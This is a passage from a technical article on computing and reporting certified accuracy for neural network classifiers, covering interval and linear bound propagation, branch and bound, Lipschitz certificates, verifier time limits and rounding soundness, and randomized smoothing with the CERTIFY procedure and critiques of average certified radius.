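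Each input range starts with half-width ε, so the initial ranges form exactly the ℓ∞ ball. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. If the ranges entering the layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, the output ranges have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU, the verifier applies the function to both ends of each range. At the last layer, it bounds the differences f<sub>y</sub> − f<sub>j</sub> directly, because bounding each score separately and then subtracting would give a looser result.

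The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice. Its weakness is that it treats values as independent even when they come from the same input. Suppose the toy network also passes x<sub>1</sub> straight to the output:

$$y=1.5+x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$$

The true minimum of y is 0.5. IBP combines the lowest value of x<sub>1</sub>, −1, with the highest ReLU output, 2, and returns a lower bound of −1.5. No input produces both values, because the ReLU output reaches 2 only when x<sub>1</sub> is 1. Mao and colleagues cite earlier findings that such errors grow exponentially with network depth.

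### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps some of the information that IBP discards about how values depend on the input. CROWN, a widely used version, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input s to a ReLU can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

$$\alpha s\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(s)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(s-l)}{u-l}\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\in[0,1]$$

If s cannot change sign within the ball, the ReLU is already linear there and needs no approximation. CROWN works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU with whichever line keeps the result a valid lower bound. It ends with a linear function a·x + c that never exceeds the margin. The minimum of that function over an ℓ∞ ball around x<sub>0</sub> has a simple formula:

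$$a\cdot x_0+c-\varepsilon\|a\|_1$$

Here ‖a‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

In the second toy network, s ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper line is s/2 + 1. Substituting it for the ReLU gives y ≥ 0.5 + x<sub>1</sub>/2 − x<sub>2</sub>/2, which has a minimum of −0.5. This is closer to the true value of 0.5 than the −1.5 from IBP, but it is still negative, so it doesn't certify the input.

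Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so a verifier can search for the slopes that produce the best bound. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN does this by gradient ascent. CROWN-IBP saves time by taking l and u from interval bounds and using the lines only to bound the final output. According to Li and colleagues, the computation required grows with the square of the layer width for interval bounds and with its cube for linear relaxation.

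### Branch and bound

A verifier can remove the remaining error by considering cases. A neuron is unstable if the input to its ReLU can have either sign within the ball. Branch and bound picks an unstable neuron, treats the two signs as separate subproblems and computes a new lower bound for each. In the second toy network, if x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> is positive or zero, the ReLU returns x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>, and y equals 1.5 − x<sub>2</sub>, which is at least 0.5. If the sum is negative, the ReLU returns 0, and y equals 1.5 + x<sub>1</sub>, which is also at least 0.5. Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete.

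A network with k unstable neurons can have up to 2<sup>k</sup> combinations of signs. Mao and colleagues certified a convolutional network with roughly 230,000 ReLU neurons on CIFAR-10. They estimated that at least 1.53% of the neurons, or about 3,500, were unstable at radius 2/255 after one kind of certified training. Checking every combination would be impossible. But each split also tightens the bounds on other neurons, and the verifier can drop a subproblem as soon as its bound is positive, so on many inputs it finishes after few splits.

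Much of the recent progress has come from handling the subproblems efficiently. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN feeds the sign constraints back into its linear bounds and adds constraints, called cutting planes, that rule out impossible combinations. Kaulen and colleagues processed up to 1,024 subproblems at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

No such improvement makes complete verification fast in the worst case. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so computer scientists do not expect any algorithm to solve every instance in time polynomial in the network's size. Approximation is hard too. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete verifier could certify.

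### Lipschitz certificates

Interval bound propagation (IBP) suits the ℓ∞ norm because its ball is a box. To handle an ℓ2 ball of radius 1, IBP would have to enclose it in a box that contains every possible image, and Mao and colleagues point out that the resulting bounds would be meaningless. Lipschitz certificates work with the ℓ2 norm directly and involve no search.

A network has Lipschitz constant L if its vector of scores never moves more than L times as far as its input:

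$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2\le L\,\|x'-x\|_2$$

The lead of the top class over a rival is the difference between two scores. It shrinks fastest when the top score falls and the rival's score rises by the same amount. If each moves by t, the lead shrinks by 2t while the score vector moves a distance of √2·t. The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2 times the distance that the scores move, or √2·L times the size of the perturbation. The label cannot change until the lead reaches zero, so the certified radius can be set to

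$$R=\frac{f_{\text{top}}(x)-f_{\text{second}}(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

and the distance to the nearest input with a different label is at least R.

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives an image scores of 1.9 for the correct class and 1.3 for the runner-up. The lead is 0.6, so R is 0.6/1.414, or about 0.424. This just exceeds 108/255, about 0.4235, the largest of the customary radii for Lipschitz networks. If the runner-up had scored 1.4, R would have been about 0.354, and the image would have counted at 72/255 but not at 108/255.

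L is hard to compute exactly, so in practice the formula uses an upper bound, usually the product of the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector. This product grows quickly with the number of layers. If seven layers can each double a distance, the bound on L is 128, and a lead of 0.6 certifies a radius of only 0.0033, less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The whole network may stretch distances far less, because the layers rarely stretch in the same direction. Li and colleagues describe Lipschitz bounds as loose for typical networks but potentially tight for networks trained to keep the bounds small.

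In a Lipschitz network, the designer fixes these factors in advance, often at 1. Certifying an input then takes one run of the network and a division, so the certified accuracy does not depend on a time limit. However, this approach restricts the architecture, and Cullen and colleagues note that these techniques support fewer kinds of network than randomized smoothing does.

### One network, several certified accuracies

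For other networks, certified accuracy depends on the time budget as well as on the network and the verifier. Mao and colleagues applied three verifiers of increasing strength to the same CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The table gives the results for two of them. One was trained by minimising an IBP bound on its worst-case loss, and the other with MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted sum of that bound and the loss under a PGD attack.

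| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

For the IBP-trained network, the verifier that needs the least compute already finds nearly all the certificates. But the certified accuracy of the MTL-IBP network ranges from 0.62% to 64.41%, depending only on the verifier. With interval bounds alone, the MTL-IBP network would have looked worse than the IBP-trained one, even though it has higher certified accuracy under the strongest verifier.

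The gap between certified and adversarial accuracy is 0.11 percentage points for IBP (11 of the 10,000 test images) and 3.28 points for MTL-IBP (328 images). The MTL-IBP network is more robust despite its wider gap. Even if all 328 undecided images were vulnerable, it would be robust on 64.41% of the test set, while the IBP-trained network could reach at most 56.10%.

The wider gap comes with more unstable neurons. Mao and colleagues estimate that 0.97% to 1.26% of neurons were unstable in the IBP-trained network and 1.53% to 3.42% in the MTL-IBP network. Training that relies heavily on interval bounds pushes neurons away from the point where they change sign, which makes proofs easy but lowers clean accuracy.

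Adversarial training helps a verifier much less. On MNIST at radius 0.1, a network that Mao and colleagues trained only to resist PGD had an adversarial accuracy of 98.97% and a certified accuracy of approximately 0%, while their best certifiably trained network had 98.58% and 98.52%. As on CIFAR-10, the zero is extrapolated from ten images on which MN-BaB reached its limit of 1,000 seconds. The shortcut is understandable, because running the whole test set at that rate would have taken up to 115 days on one machine, but ten failures are weak evidence for a figure of exactly zero. If the ten images were a random sample, a certified accuracy as high as 26% would still be compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

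Network size probably contributes to this failure. Li and colleagues report that complete verifiers have certified high robustness for small networks with strong empirical defences, which aim to resist known attacks. The networks of Mao and colleagues have over ten million parameters.

Switching between two strong verifiers changes certified accuracy much less than switching from a weak verifier to a strong one. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Both certified the same 6,436 images, and only 15 others were certified by one verifier but not the other. Counting an image if either verifier certifies it would be sound, but Mao and colleagues judged the gain too small to justify the extra computing time.

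### The time limit

Verification can take longer than training. Mao and colleagues trained their MTL-IBP network for 2/255 in about 10 hours and needed about 75 hours to certify it. Kaulen and colleagues spent an average of 47 seconds per image on comparable networks, or more than five days for each network on a powerful GPU. At 8/255, the average was only 12 seconds, because the networks that people train for this larger radius have tighter bounds, which let fast methods decide most of the inputs that are provable at all.

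Kaulen and colleagues also tested how much the time limit matters. They had trained many versions of each method with different settings to find its Pareto front, the versions for which neither clean nor certified accuracy can rise without the other falling. On CIFAR-10, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the fronts almost unchanged. At 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR, another certified training method. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these totals fell by a factor of six or seven. On TinyImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds to preserve the fronts.

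In the MTL-IBP runs, 84% of the total computation time came after the first 100 seconds on each image. Most of that time went to a few hard images, many of which were still undecided at the time limit.

Certified accuracy continued to rise a little with longer time limits, so Kaulen and colleagues recommend a short limit for choosing among versions and a long one for the final figure in a paper. Still, they would prefer that researchers train networks that are quick to verify rather than add a few more certificates through longer runs.

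A time limit in seconds is only meaningful if the hardware is known. Both groups allowed 1,000 seconds on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but Mao and colleagues used an Nvidia L4 and Kaulen and colleagues an Nvidia H100, a much faster GPU that can examine more subproblems in the same time. To address this, the organisers of VNN-COMP have every team choose from a short list of equally priced cloud machines. A paper can at least name the verifier, its version and settings, the time limit and the GPU. It should also state how many inputs ended undecided, because only those could still be certified with more computation.

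### Rounding errors and the deployed network

A certificate is a theorem about a function of real numbers, but computers round their results. A verifier might report a lower bound of 0.000001 when the exact bound is slightly negative, and then certify an input that isn't robust. A verifier can prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact value stays inside the computed range. Some complete verifiers instead use a general-purpose optimisation solver. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, warn that such solvers may contain heuristics that break soundness, and they cite earlier work that exploited numerical errors in a solver to make a verifier give wrong results.

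Their own result concerns the network that runs in practice. They call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the exact output of the network, and practically sound if it correctly bounds the rounded output that a particular computer produces. The result of rounded arithmetic depends on the order of operations and on the precision. In double precision, rounding downwards, 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>53</sup> is 0 when a computer works from left to right, because it cannot store 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 exactly. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. Worked from left to right, 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> is 0 in single precision and 1 in double. Parallel hardware may also change the order of operations from one run to the next, so a network can give different outputs for the same input.

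Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound in theory but unsound in practice. Even with careful interval arithmetic, the computed bounds are guaranteed to contain the deployed network's output only if the verifier uses an order of operations that produces the most extreme value. They also built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the precision or the order of operations in the deployment environment. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound these networks' outputs correctly. More exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the deployed network would still round.

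These networks were designed to be malicious, so the result does not mean that published certified accuracies are badly wrong. In an ordinary network, rounding normally changes the scores by far less than the typical margin, and only inputs whose worst-case margin is close to zero are at risk. The danger is greater for someone who gets a network from an untrusted supplier and relies on a certificate to rule out bad behaviour.

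Other kinds of certificate have similar weaknesses. The usual algorithm for measuring how much a layer can stretch a vector approaches the true value from below, so stopping it too early makes L too small and every Lipschitz radius too large. The theorem behind randomized smoothing assumes exact Gaussian noise, but a computer draws its noise from a finite set of numbers and rounds again when it adds the noise to the image.

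Szász and colleagues conclude that verification must account for the deployment environment. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with a fixed number of digits after the point, as a promising alternative because its rounding errors have known limits. Without it, an author can still take precautions, though none amounts to a proof for the deployed network. The author can fix the precision and software version, certify only inputs whose lower bound exceeds a small safety margin, and name the environment in which the classifier will run.

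### Bugs in the verifier

A false certificate raises certified accuracy, so a bug that makes a verifier unsound can be mistaken for an improvement. The clearest warning sign is an attack that succeeds on a certified input. Anyone computing the number can check for this by attacking the certified inputs at the same ε, preferably on the deployed version of the network. A failed attack is less conclusive, because a harmful perturbation may exist but be hard to find.

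*SoundnessBench* (2024) uses that difficulty to test verifiers. It provides 26 networks trained to misclassify particular points in the ball while resisting attacks almost everywhere else. There are 206 of these planted counterexamples, and a verifier's developers need not see them. Ordinary attacks rarely find them, so the verifier has to attempt a proof, and any proof of robustness it reports for these instances must be wrong. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of the test in which every instance has a counterexample. A single false certificate reveals a problem with the verifier, though passing the test does not prove the verifier correct.

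The scoring in VNN-COMP also discourages false proofs. Under Ladner and colleagues' 2026 rules, a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and a wrong answer loses 150, so one wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must produce it.

Rounding complicates even this check. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove an input robust, another could offer a counterexample just outside the permitted ball, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the perturbed input must lie exactly within the constraints, and the organisers run it through the network with fixed software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points but does not count against a verifier that reported a proof.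 Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that, for such borderline cases, no such rule can give an answer independent of the implementation.

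## Computing and reporting the number for a smoothed classifier

Deterministic verifiers analyze a network's weights, which takes too much computation for the large networks that ImageNet requires. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and derives a certificate from how often the copies receive the same label. The resulting certified accuracy depends on the noise level σ, the number of noisy copies and the permitted chance of error, so a reader needs all three to interpret it.

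### The guarantee

Smoothing turns a base classifier f into a new classifier g, whose label is the one that f gives most often under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\bigl[f(x+\eta)=c\bigr],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose the top label has a probability of at least p, and p is greater than 1/2. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then gives the same label after every perturbation whose ℓ2 length is less than

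$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse. The radius is 0 at p = 0.5, σ at p = 0.841, 2σ at p = 0.977 and 3σ at p = 0.9987.

The proof looks for the base classifier that would lose the top label fastest as the input moves. That classifier turns out to divide the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. Noise crosses the boundary with probability 1 − p, so the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p) from x. If an attacker moves the input a distance d towards it, the probability of the top label falls to

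$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma\bigr)$$

This probability stays above 1/2 as long as d is less than R. Every other base classifier with the same p gives the top label at least this probability, so the guarantee holds for any network.

The formula uses only one number about f, so it often understates robustness. It is exact for a linear classifier with two classes, but smoothing is an incomplete method in general. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version gives every input the same label, yet the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

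The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On ImageNet, a noise vector with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, about a hundred times the largest radius that the usual procedure can certify at that σ. A network trained only on clean images would fail on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images, using a separate network for each σ.

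### CERTIFY, step by step

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure, CERTIFY, handles one input as follows.

1. It runs the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and takes the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. It runs the base classifier on 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how many receive the candidate label.
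3. It converts the count into a lower confidence bound p on the candidate's probability, with a chance of error of at most α = 0.001.
4. If p is greater than 1/2, it returns the candidate label and the radius σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p). Otherwise it abstains.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the probability at which a count this high or higher would occur only 0.1% of the time. The copies in step 2 must be new because the top label in step 1 may have come first partly by luck, and reusing those copies would inflate the bound. A wrong candidate does not affect soundness, because its true probability is at most 1/2 and CERTIFY therefore nearly always abstains. The input then counts against certified accuracy.

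Suppose σ is 0.5 and the input is a picture of a cat. In step 1, 91 of the 100 copies receive the label "cat". In step 2, 90,000 of the 100,000 copies do. The estimated probability is 0.9, and the lower bound is 0.8970. Since Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.8970) is 1.265, the certified radius is 0.632. The picture counts towards certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 but not at 0.75. If step 2 had used only 1,000 copies and 900 had received the label, the bound would have been 0.867 and the radius about 0.56.

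CERTIFY also gives something away by design. The full theorem uses an upper bound q on the probability of the runner-up label as well:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(q)\bigr)$$

CERTIFY sets q to 1 − p, as if one other label had all the remaining probability, and the expression then reduces to σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p). *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) points out that this radius is never larger than the one that uses the runner-up's actual probability. It can be much smaller. When the top two labels have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the full formula gives 0.55σ and the simpler one gives 0.25σ. Cohen and colleagues accepted the smaller radius because they observed that one other label usually does have most of the remaining probability. Anyone who estimates both probabilities has to divide α between the two bounds, because either could be wrong.

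The sampling makes certification slow. On their GPU, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. They certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 500 from ImageNet. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the full set of 50,000 ImageNet images would have taken more than 1,500 hours.

### Why the certified accuracy is approximate

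The figure is approximate because CERTIFY may, with probability at most α, certify an input at radius ε even though g is not robust at that radius.

With α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5 among 500 inputs and at most 10 among 10,000. These limits are pessimistic because reaching them would require every input to lack robustness at ε and have a p just below the threshold. When p is well below the threshold, the probability of a false certificate is far below 0.001.

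The 99.9% confidence applies to each certificate separately, so an author can't claim it for the statement that every certificate in a CIFAR-10 evaluation is correct. By a union bound, the chance of at least one false certificate is at most the sum of the separate chances of error. With a 0.1% chance of error per input, that sum is 0.5 for 500 inputs. For 10,000 inputs it is 10, and the bound is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1.

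A claim about the total is still possible. Let A be the approximate certified accuracy on m test inputs, and let t = ln(1/ρ)/m. The appendix of Cohen and colleagues' paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

$$\text{true robust accuracy of } g\ \ge\ \frac{A-\alpha-t/3-\sqrt{2t\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}}{1-\alpha}$$

Subtracting α from A removes the expected share of false certificates. The two terms that contain t allow for the chance that more occur than expected. With ρ = 0.001, an approximate certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images becomes a lower bound of 48.0%, and 43% on 10,000 images becomes 42.8%. Cohen and colleagues judged the difference negligible and left the correction out of their main results. The proof requires errors to be independent across inputs, so the code should draw new noise for each one. The correction covers the randomness in CERTIFY but not the choice of test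 inputs, and that choice usually matters more.

A smaller α can also make it very likely that all the certificates are correct at once. If CERTIFY runs on 10,000 inputs with α = 0.0000001, the union bound on the probability that any certificate is wrong is 0.001. In the cat example, the radius would shrink only from 0.632 to 0.627, because the confidence bound depends weakly on α. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α.

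A large α weakens the claim. In their main comparison, Park and colleagues ran the standard sampling method with 10,000 samples and α = 0.25, and reported that it certified 70.88% of CIFAR-10 images at some positive radius. Applying the correction above gives a lower bound of about 59%. The real number of false certificates was probably small, but the stated confidence level isn't enough to show that.

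Their own method, RRISE, replaces sampling at test time with one run of a second network that predicts p. They lower each prediction by a fixed amount, chosen on held-out inputs so that the result is a valid lower bound at least 75% of the time, averaged over inputs. The second network could overestimate p on every input of some rare kind without violating the guarantee, whereas CERTIFY limits the chance of error for each input separately. A figure from such a method needs its own description of the guarantee, even if it is also called certified accuracy at confidence 1 − α.

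### The ideal classifier and the deployed one

The theorem is about g, which nobody can compute exactly, so a deployed system also has to sample. Cohen and colleagues give a second procedure for this, PREDICT, which runs the base classifier on n noisy copies of the input and compares the counts of the two most frequent labels. If a fair coin could plausibly have produced the difference, PREDICT abstains. Otherwise it returns the more frequent label, which differs from g(x) with probability at most α.

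PREDICT needs far fewer samples than CERTIFY because it only has to identify the top label. The results below are for an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25.

| Noisy copies | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Most of the abstentions at 100 copies were on images that g would have misclassified anyway. Cohen and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 67% for this classifier, which is the share of images that CERTIFY labels correctly without abstaining. A smoothed classifier's clean accuracy depends on the procedure used to compute it, so an author should name that procedure.

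Abstention is a greater concern under attack. Near the edge of the certified ball, the top label may have a probability only slightly above 1/2, and PREDICT then can't distinguish it from the runner-up. In the cat example, where the certified radius is 0.632, a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.60 in the worst case. With 100 copies, α = 0.001 and the votes split between two labels, PREDICT needs at least 67 votes for one of them, so it would abstain about nine times in ten. With 1,000 copies, it would almost never abstain.

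The certificate remains valid because g still labels the perturbed picture "cat". But certified accuracy at radius ε does not guarantee that a sampled classifier answers correctly on that share of attacked inputs. If an abstention would cause problems, the developer has to specify how many copies the deployed classifier uses and certify a stronger property. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying the radius within which the top label stays ahead of the runner-up by a chosen margin.

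### The cap on the radius

The number of samples limits the radius, however robust the classifier is. The best possible outcome is that all n copies receive the candidate label. If the label's true probability were p, this would happen with probability p<sup>n</sup>. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value at which this equals α, so p = α<sup>1/n</sup> and

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\alpha^{1/n}\bigr)$$

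With n = 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, the lower bound on p is at most 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ. More samples raise this cap very slowly.

| Samples, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Cap on R | Cap at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
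| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

A plot of certified accuracy against radius therefore falls gradually and then drops to zero at the cap. For Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy is 25% at a radius of 0.75 and 0% at 1.0. The zero is due to the number of samples used and is not evidence that the classifier fails at 1.0. With ten times as many samples, some images might be certifiable at that radius.

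Certifying a radius near the cap also requires the base classifier to give almost all noisy copies the same label. A radius of 0.75 at σ = 0.25 requires a top-label probability of at least 0.9987, so the classifier can give a different label to only slightly more than one noisy copy in a thousand.

When a paper summarises certified radii, the cap can be mistaken for a property of the classifier. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 samples per input and reports, for one model, median certified radii of 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. With α = 0.001, the formula gives caps of exactly those values, so at least half of the inputs behind each median had reached the cap. The medians double with σ because the cap does, and the doubling does not measure how far the model's robustness extends.

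### Tables that pick the best σ

A larger σ raises both the cap and the factor that multiplies Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p), but the extra noise makes images harder to recognise, so p falls. In their summary of ImageNet results, Cohen and colleagues chose the best σ for each radius and reported certified accuracies of 49%, 37%, 19% and 12% at radii of 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. The corresponding clean accuracies were 67%, 57%, 57% and 44%.

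No single classifier attains all four certified accuracies. The fuller results in the paper's appendix show which classifier attains each one. The zeros in the row for σ = 0.25 follow from the cap.

| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |
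| Best σ | 67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

The fuller results also show an error in the summary, which attributes the 19% at radius 2.0 to the classifier with σ = 0.50 and a clean accuracy of 57%. That classifier can't certify any radius beyond 1.91 (3.81σ). The 19% belongs to the classifier with σ = 1.00, whose clean accuracy is 44%. Comparing each radius with 3.81σ is a quick way to catch such mistakes.

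None of these classifiers is best at every radius. Only the one with σ = 1.00 has any certificates at radius 3.0, but its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 11 points below the best of the three. The bottom row of the table describes the three classifiers as a set, and a user picks one of them based on which radius matters.

Choosing σ by certified accuracy alone can also greatly reduce clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.50 has a certified accuracy of 43%, and the one with σ = 0.25 has 42%. A best-σ table would therefore report the classifier with σ = 0.50. But its clean accuracy is 66%, compared with 77% for the one with σ = 0.25, which most users would prefer.

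A system that chooses σ separately for each input to avoid the trade-off can lose its guarantee, because the theorem assumes that σ is the same throughout the ball. An attacker's perturbation may change the choice of σ, and the certificate for the original σ doesn't cover the new one. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that early methods of this kind usually broke the guarantee, but that sound ones now exist.

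Later papers differ in what they report. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy across σ at each radius and name two earlier papers that do so. They argue that this matches deterministic certified training, where researchers also fix a radius and train the best network for it. The comparison is fair, since the ℓ∞ results at 2/255 and 8/255 also come from different networks. But papers on deterministic training normally report each network's clean accuracy, and a best-σ row should also include the clean accuracy of the network behind each entry.

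Other papers keep σ fixed within each comparison. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, give the whole curve of an ImageNet system at σ = 0.5, with clean accuracy beside it. Park and colleagues use σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.10 on TinyImageNet. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) plots a separate curve for each σ, sample count and confidence level. Curves reported with their σ, n and α are the most useful form, because a reader can construct the best-σ row from them but can't recover them from the row.

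### Average certified radius

Many papers summarize the curve of certified accuracy against radius with the average certified radius (ACR), which equals the area under the curve. A gain at large radii can therefore offset a loss at small ones.

The average certified radius (ACR) has had considerable influence. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on smoothing from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten proposed customised models and claimed the best results to date. Eight of those ten reported ACR, and seven based their claim on it without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

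Their theoretical objection begins with a classifier that gives every input the same label. Noise never changes its answer, so every input that it labels correctly reaches the cap. With K equally common classes, its ACR is

$$\frac{\sigma}{K}\,\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\alpha^{1/n}\bigr)$$

which grows without limit as n increases. On CIFAR-10 with the usual 100,000 samples, this comes to only 0.38σ, so at σ = 1 the constant classifier would score below every real method that Sun and colleagues tested. But noise costs it nothing, and at σ = 2.5 its ACR would be 0.95, above all of them. ACR is therefore unsafe for comparing classifiers with different σ.

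In ordinary comparisons, the weight that ACR gives to easy inputs matters more. The slope of R with respect to p is

$$\frac{dR}{dp}=\frac{\sigma}{\varphi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)\bigr)}$$

where φ is the height of the Gaussian bell curve. The slope is about 2.5σ at p = 0.5 and, as Sun and colleagues note, more than 1,000σ close to p = 1. By their calculation, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds as much to ACR as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. An input with p below 0.5 contributes nothing at all, so a training method loses no ACR by giving up on it.

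To test whether this explained the field's progress, they deliberately trained networks to neglect hard inputs. Partway through training, their method discards the images on which the network still has a low p. It then shows the network the easiest remaining images more often and searches for noise that still causes errors on them. On CIFAR-10, it kept 91%, 80% and 58% of the training images at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, yet achieved the highest ACR at all three. The table compares it with plain training on noisy images and with CAT-RS, the previous best by ACR.

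| σ | Training | ACR | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0% |
| 0.5 | CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Discarding hard images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | Noise only | 0.534 | 51.5% | 44.1% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
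| 1.0 | CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 40.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 24.9% | 19.3% |
| 1.0 | Discarding hard images | 0.844 | 42.0% | 39.4% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 25.6% | 20.6% |

At σ = 0.5, discarding hard images raised ACR by 35% over plain training but cut clean accuracy by more than nine points. ACR alone does not show this loss, and it would also mislead someone choosing between the two networks trained on the reduced data. The σ = 1.0 network has the higher ACR, but the σ = 0.5 network has higher certified accuracy at every radius in the table up to 1.5. The σ = 1.0 network gains its advantage at radii beyond 1.9, where the cap prevents the σ = 0.5 network from certifying anything.

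The results are consistent with real progress. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.0, CAT-RS raised certified accuracy from 23.7% to 38.5%, a large gain for anyone who needs that radius. Sun and colleagues agree that the field has made progress, but object that ACR doesn't show who is worse off as a result. Their example is a face recognition system with a high ACR that never learns to recognise certain difficult faces.

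### What a fixed radius avoids

Certified accuracy at a fixed radius avoids the worst of these problems. A constant classifier scores at most the share of the most common class, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, regardless of σ and the sample budget. Each input counts at most once, so raising p further on an input that already passes doesn't increase the score.

However, certified accuracy at a fixed radius still does not count improvements on inputs that remain below its threshold. At σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 1.5 requires p to be at least 0.9987. Raising p on a hard image from 0.3 to 0.9 would turn an error into a correct prediction without changing certified accuracy at 1.5. Training for that radius alone could therefore also neglect hard images, and the method that discards them has the highest certified accuracy at 1.5 in the table. Reporting clean accuracy and certified accuracy for at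 least one small radius makes the lost accuracy visible.

ACR still depends on the sample budget, and changing the budget can even reverse a ranking. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary classifiers on a balanced two-class dataset, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier is constant, and the other labels every input correctly with p = 0.9.

| Samples | ACR of the constant classifier | ACR with p = 0.9 on every input |
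|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 samples, the constant classifier stays ahead, although it is wrong on half the inputs.

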